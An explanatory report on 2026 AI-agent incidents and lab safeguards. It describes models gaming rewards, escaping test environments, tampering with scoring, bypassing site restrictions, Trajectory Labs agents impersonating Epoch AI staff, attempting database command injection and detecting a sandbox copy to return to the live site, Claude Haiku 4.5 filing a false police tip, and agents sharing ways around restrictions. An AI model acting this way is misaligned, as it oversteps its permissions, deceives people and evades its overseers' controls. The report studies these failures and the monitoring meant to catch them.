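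Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a stronger safeguard than a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, provided the classifier recognises the action.

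The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards to commit to several practices:

- keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision first, and fix any weaknesses it finds;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access");
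- monitor each run in real time and end it if the model goes out of scope.

The advice about wording follows from the false assurance that Anthropic's models had received. An instruction remains valid even if someone has misconfigured the network. These practices are specific enough for an outsider to inspect, but a commitment to follow them is weaker evidence than an inspection.

Anthropic had started working months earlier on a possible deeper cause, which was that some training exercises let a model earn full marks by cheating or could be solved only by cheating. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for problems such as broken tasks. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated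 warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use. OpenAI had similarly discounted its testers' doubts in 2025 and the security alert in June 2026. Laboratories may gain more from changing how people respond to warnings than from producing more warnings.

To test the effect of flawed training exercises, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison is good evidence that cheating in training can produce such behaviour. It doesn't show how much the smaller number of flawed exercises in ordinary training contributed to the real intrusions, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating was the only cause.

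### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a police form. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and on 18 July it reached a page about the murder. The model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

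Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not bar it from submitting forms. The person who wrote the instructions probably had damage to a website in mind rather than a false statement to the police.

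The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic had taken about two months to notice it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had reached them, detectives on a real investigation could have wasted time on it for weeks before anyone knew it was false.

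Anthropic's disclosure also covers models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on data that websites charged for. The company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a restriction blocks a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. It also notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

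In the most drastic change, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Like keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, this is crude but easy to verify. But a test on saved web pages may not show how a model behaves on the real internet. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also notes that the suspension applies only to evaluations, although some of the actions occurred in internal use.

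The August measures would probably not have prevented the tip, because they focused on hacking tests and on models that escaped or gained unexpected internet access. This model had permission to use the internet and was filling in an ordinary form.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave advanced AI agents the task of finding benchmark answers that did not exist and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents looked for the answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They searched for hidden parts of the site, tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title.

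Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. Twice, they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back. A manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three separate events and states that the agents accessed no private data.

Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory described its own failures, and Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

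Active monitoring could have let the evaluators stop the test after the first event, and full reporting lets other evaluators learn from what happened. The consent standard is the hardest to meet, because an agent on the open internet could reach almost any website and an evaluator can't ask every owner in advance. The standard would lead evaluators to use closed copies of websites, on a network that blocks the original addresses. Trajectory had a copy but evidently had not blocked access to the live site.

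Anthropic's August guidance had warned evaluators about unsolvable tasks and open internet access. It was written for organisations testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so it may not have applied to Trajectory. An evaluator studying misconduct may also have a good reason to set an impossible task, to see what the agent does when honest methods fail, and this makes the closed network more important.

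Neely thinks that reports like these will do more than legislation to set standards, just as insurers' inspections set standards for ships and electrical goods before governments regulated them. He acknowledges that two reports are little evidence for this. Insurers could also refuse to cover an unsafe ship, whereas Epoch can only publish recommendations and hope that evaluators adopt them. One advantage of having two accounts is that the organisation whose website the agents probed could contradict the one that ran the test.

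### Have the changes worked?

An incident can fairly test a company's new measures only if it happened after the company introduced them and in an area they were meant to cover. The false police tip became public in October, but it happened six weeks before Anthropic's August announcement. Trajectory's test came after the announcement, but Anthropic's guidance may not have covered it. None of the incidents described here clearly meets both conditions. That is mildly encouraging, but only a few months have passed, and laboratories have sometimes taken months to find incidents in their own records.

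The better behaviour of recent Claude models in simulations offers some support, although they may have recognised the tests.

The most relevant outside opinion is METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which suggests that readers who have only the public reports may be too optimistic. They were assessing the situation in July, so their review does not settle whether the August measures helped.

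OpenAI's voluntary disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three intrusions. When Anthropic published them, it encouraged other laboratories to search their records too, but the evidence that others did so in response is weaker. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, but the timing alone can't show whether Anthropic's appeal influenced that disclosure.

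Outsiders have also found cases on their own. On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used a small German volunteer wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues think these were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had noticed the posts but not disclosed them. If they are right, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out a case that outsiders considered important.

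Later that month, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archives, along with aggressive probing of other government sites. They found no case in which the agents had obtained non-public information. Their evidence came from a Portuguese web archive and a public website-scanning service that the agents had used to send requests. Researchers can repeat this kind of search without a laboratory's permission, but it finds only agents that leave public traces. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's private systems, only the laboratory, the affected company or an investigator with access can search the logs that record it.
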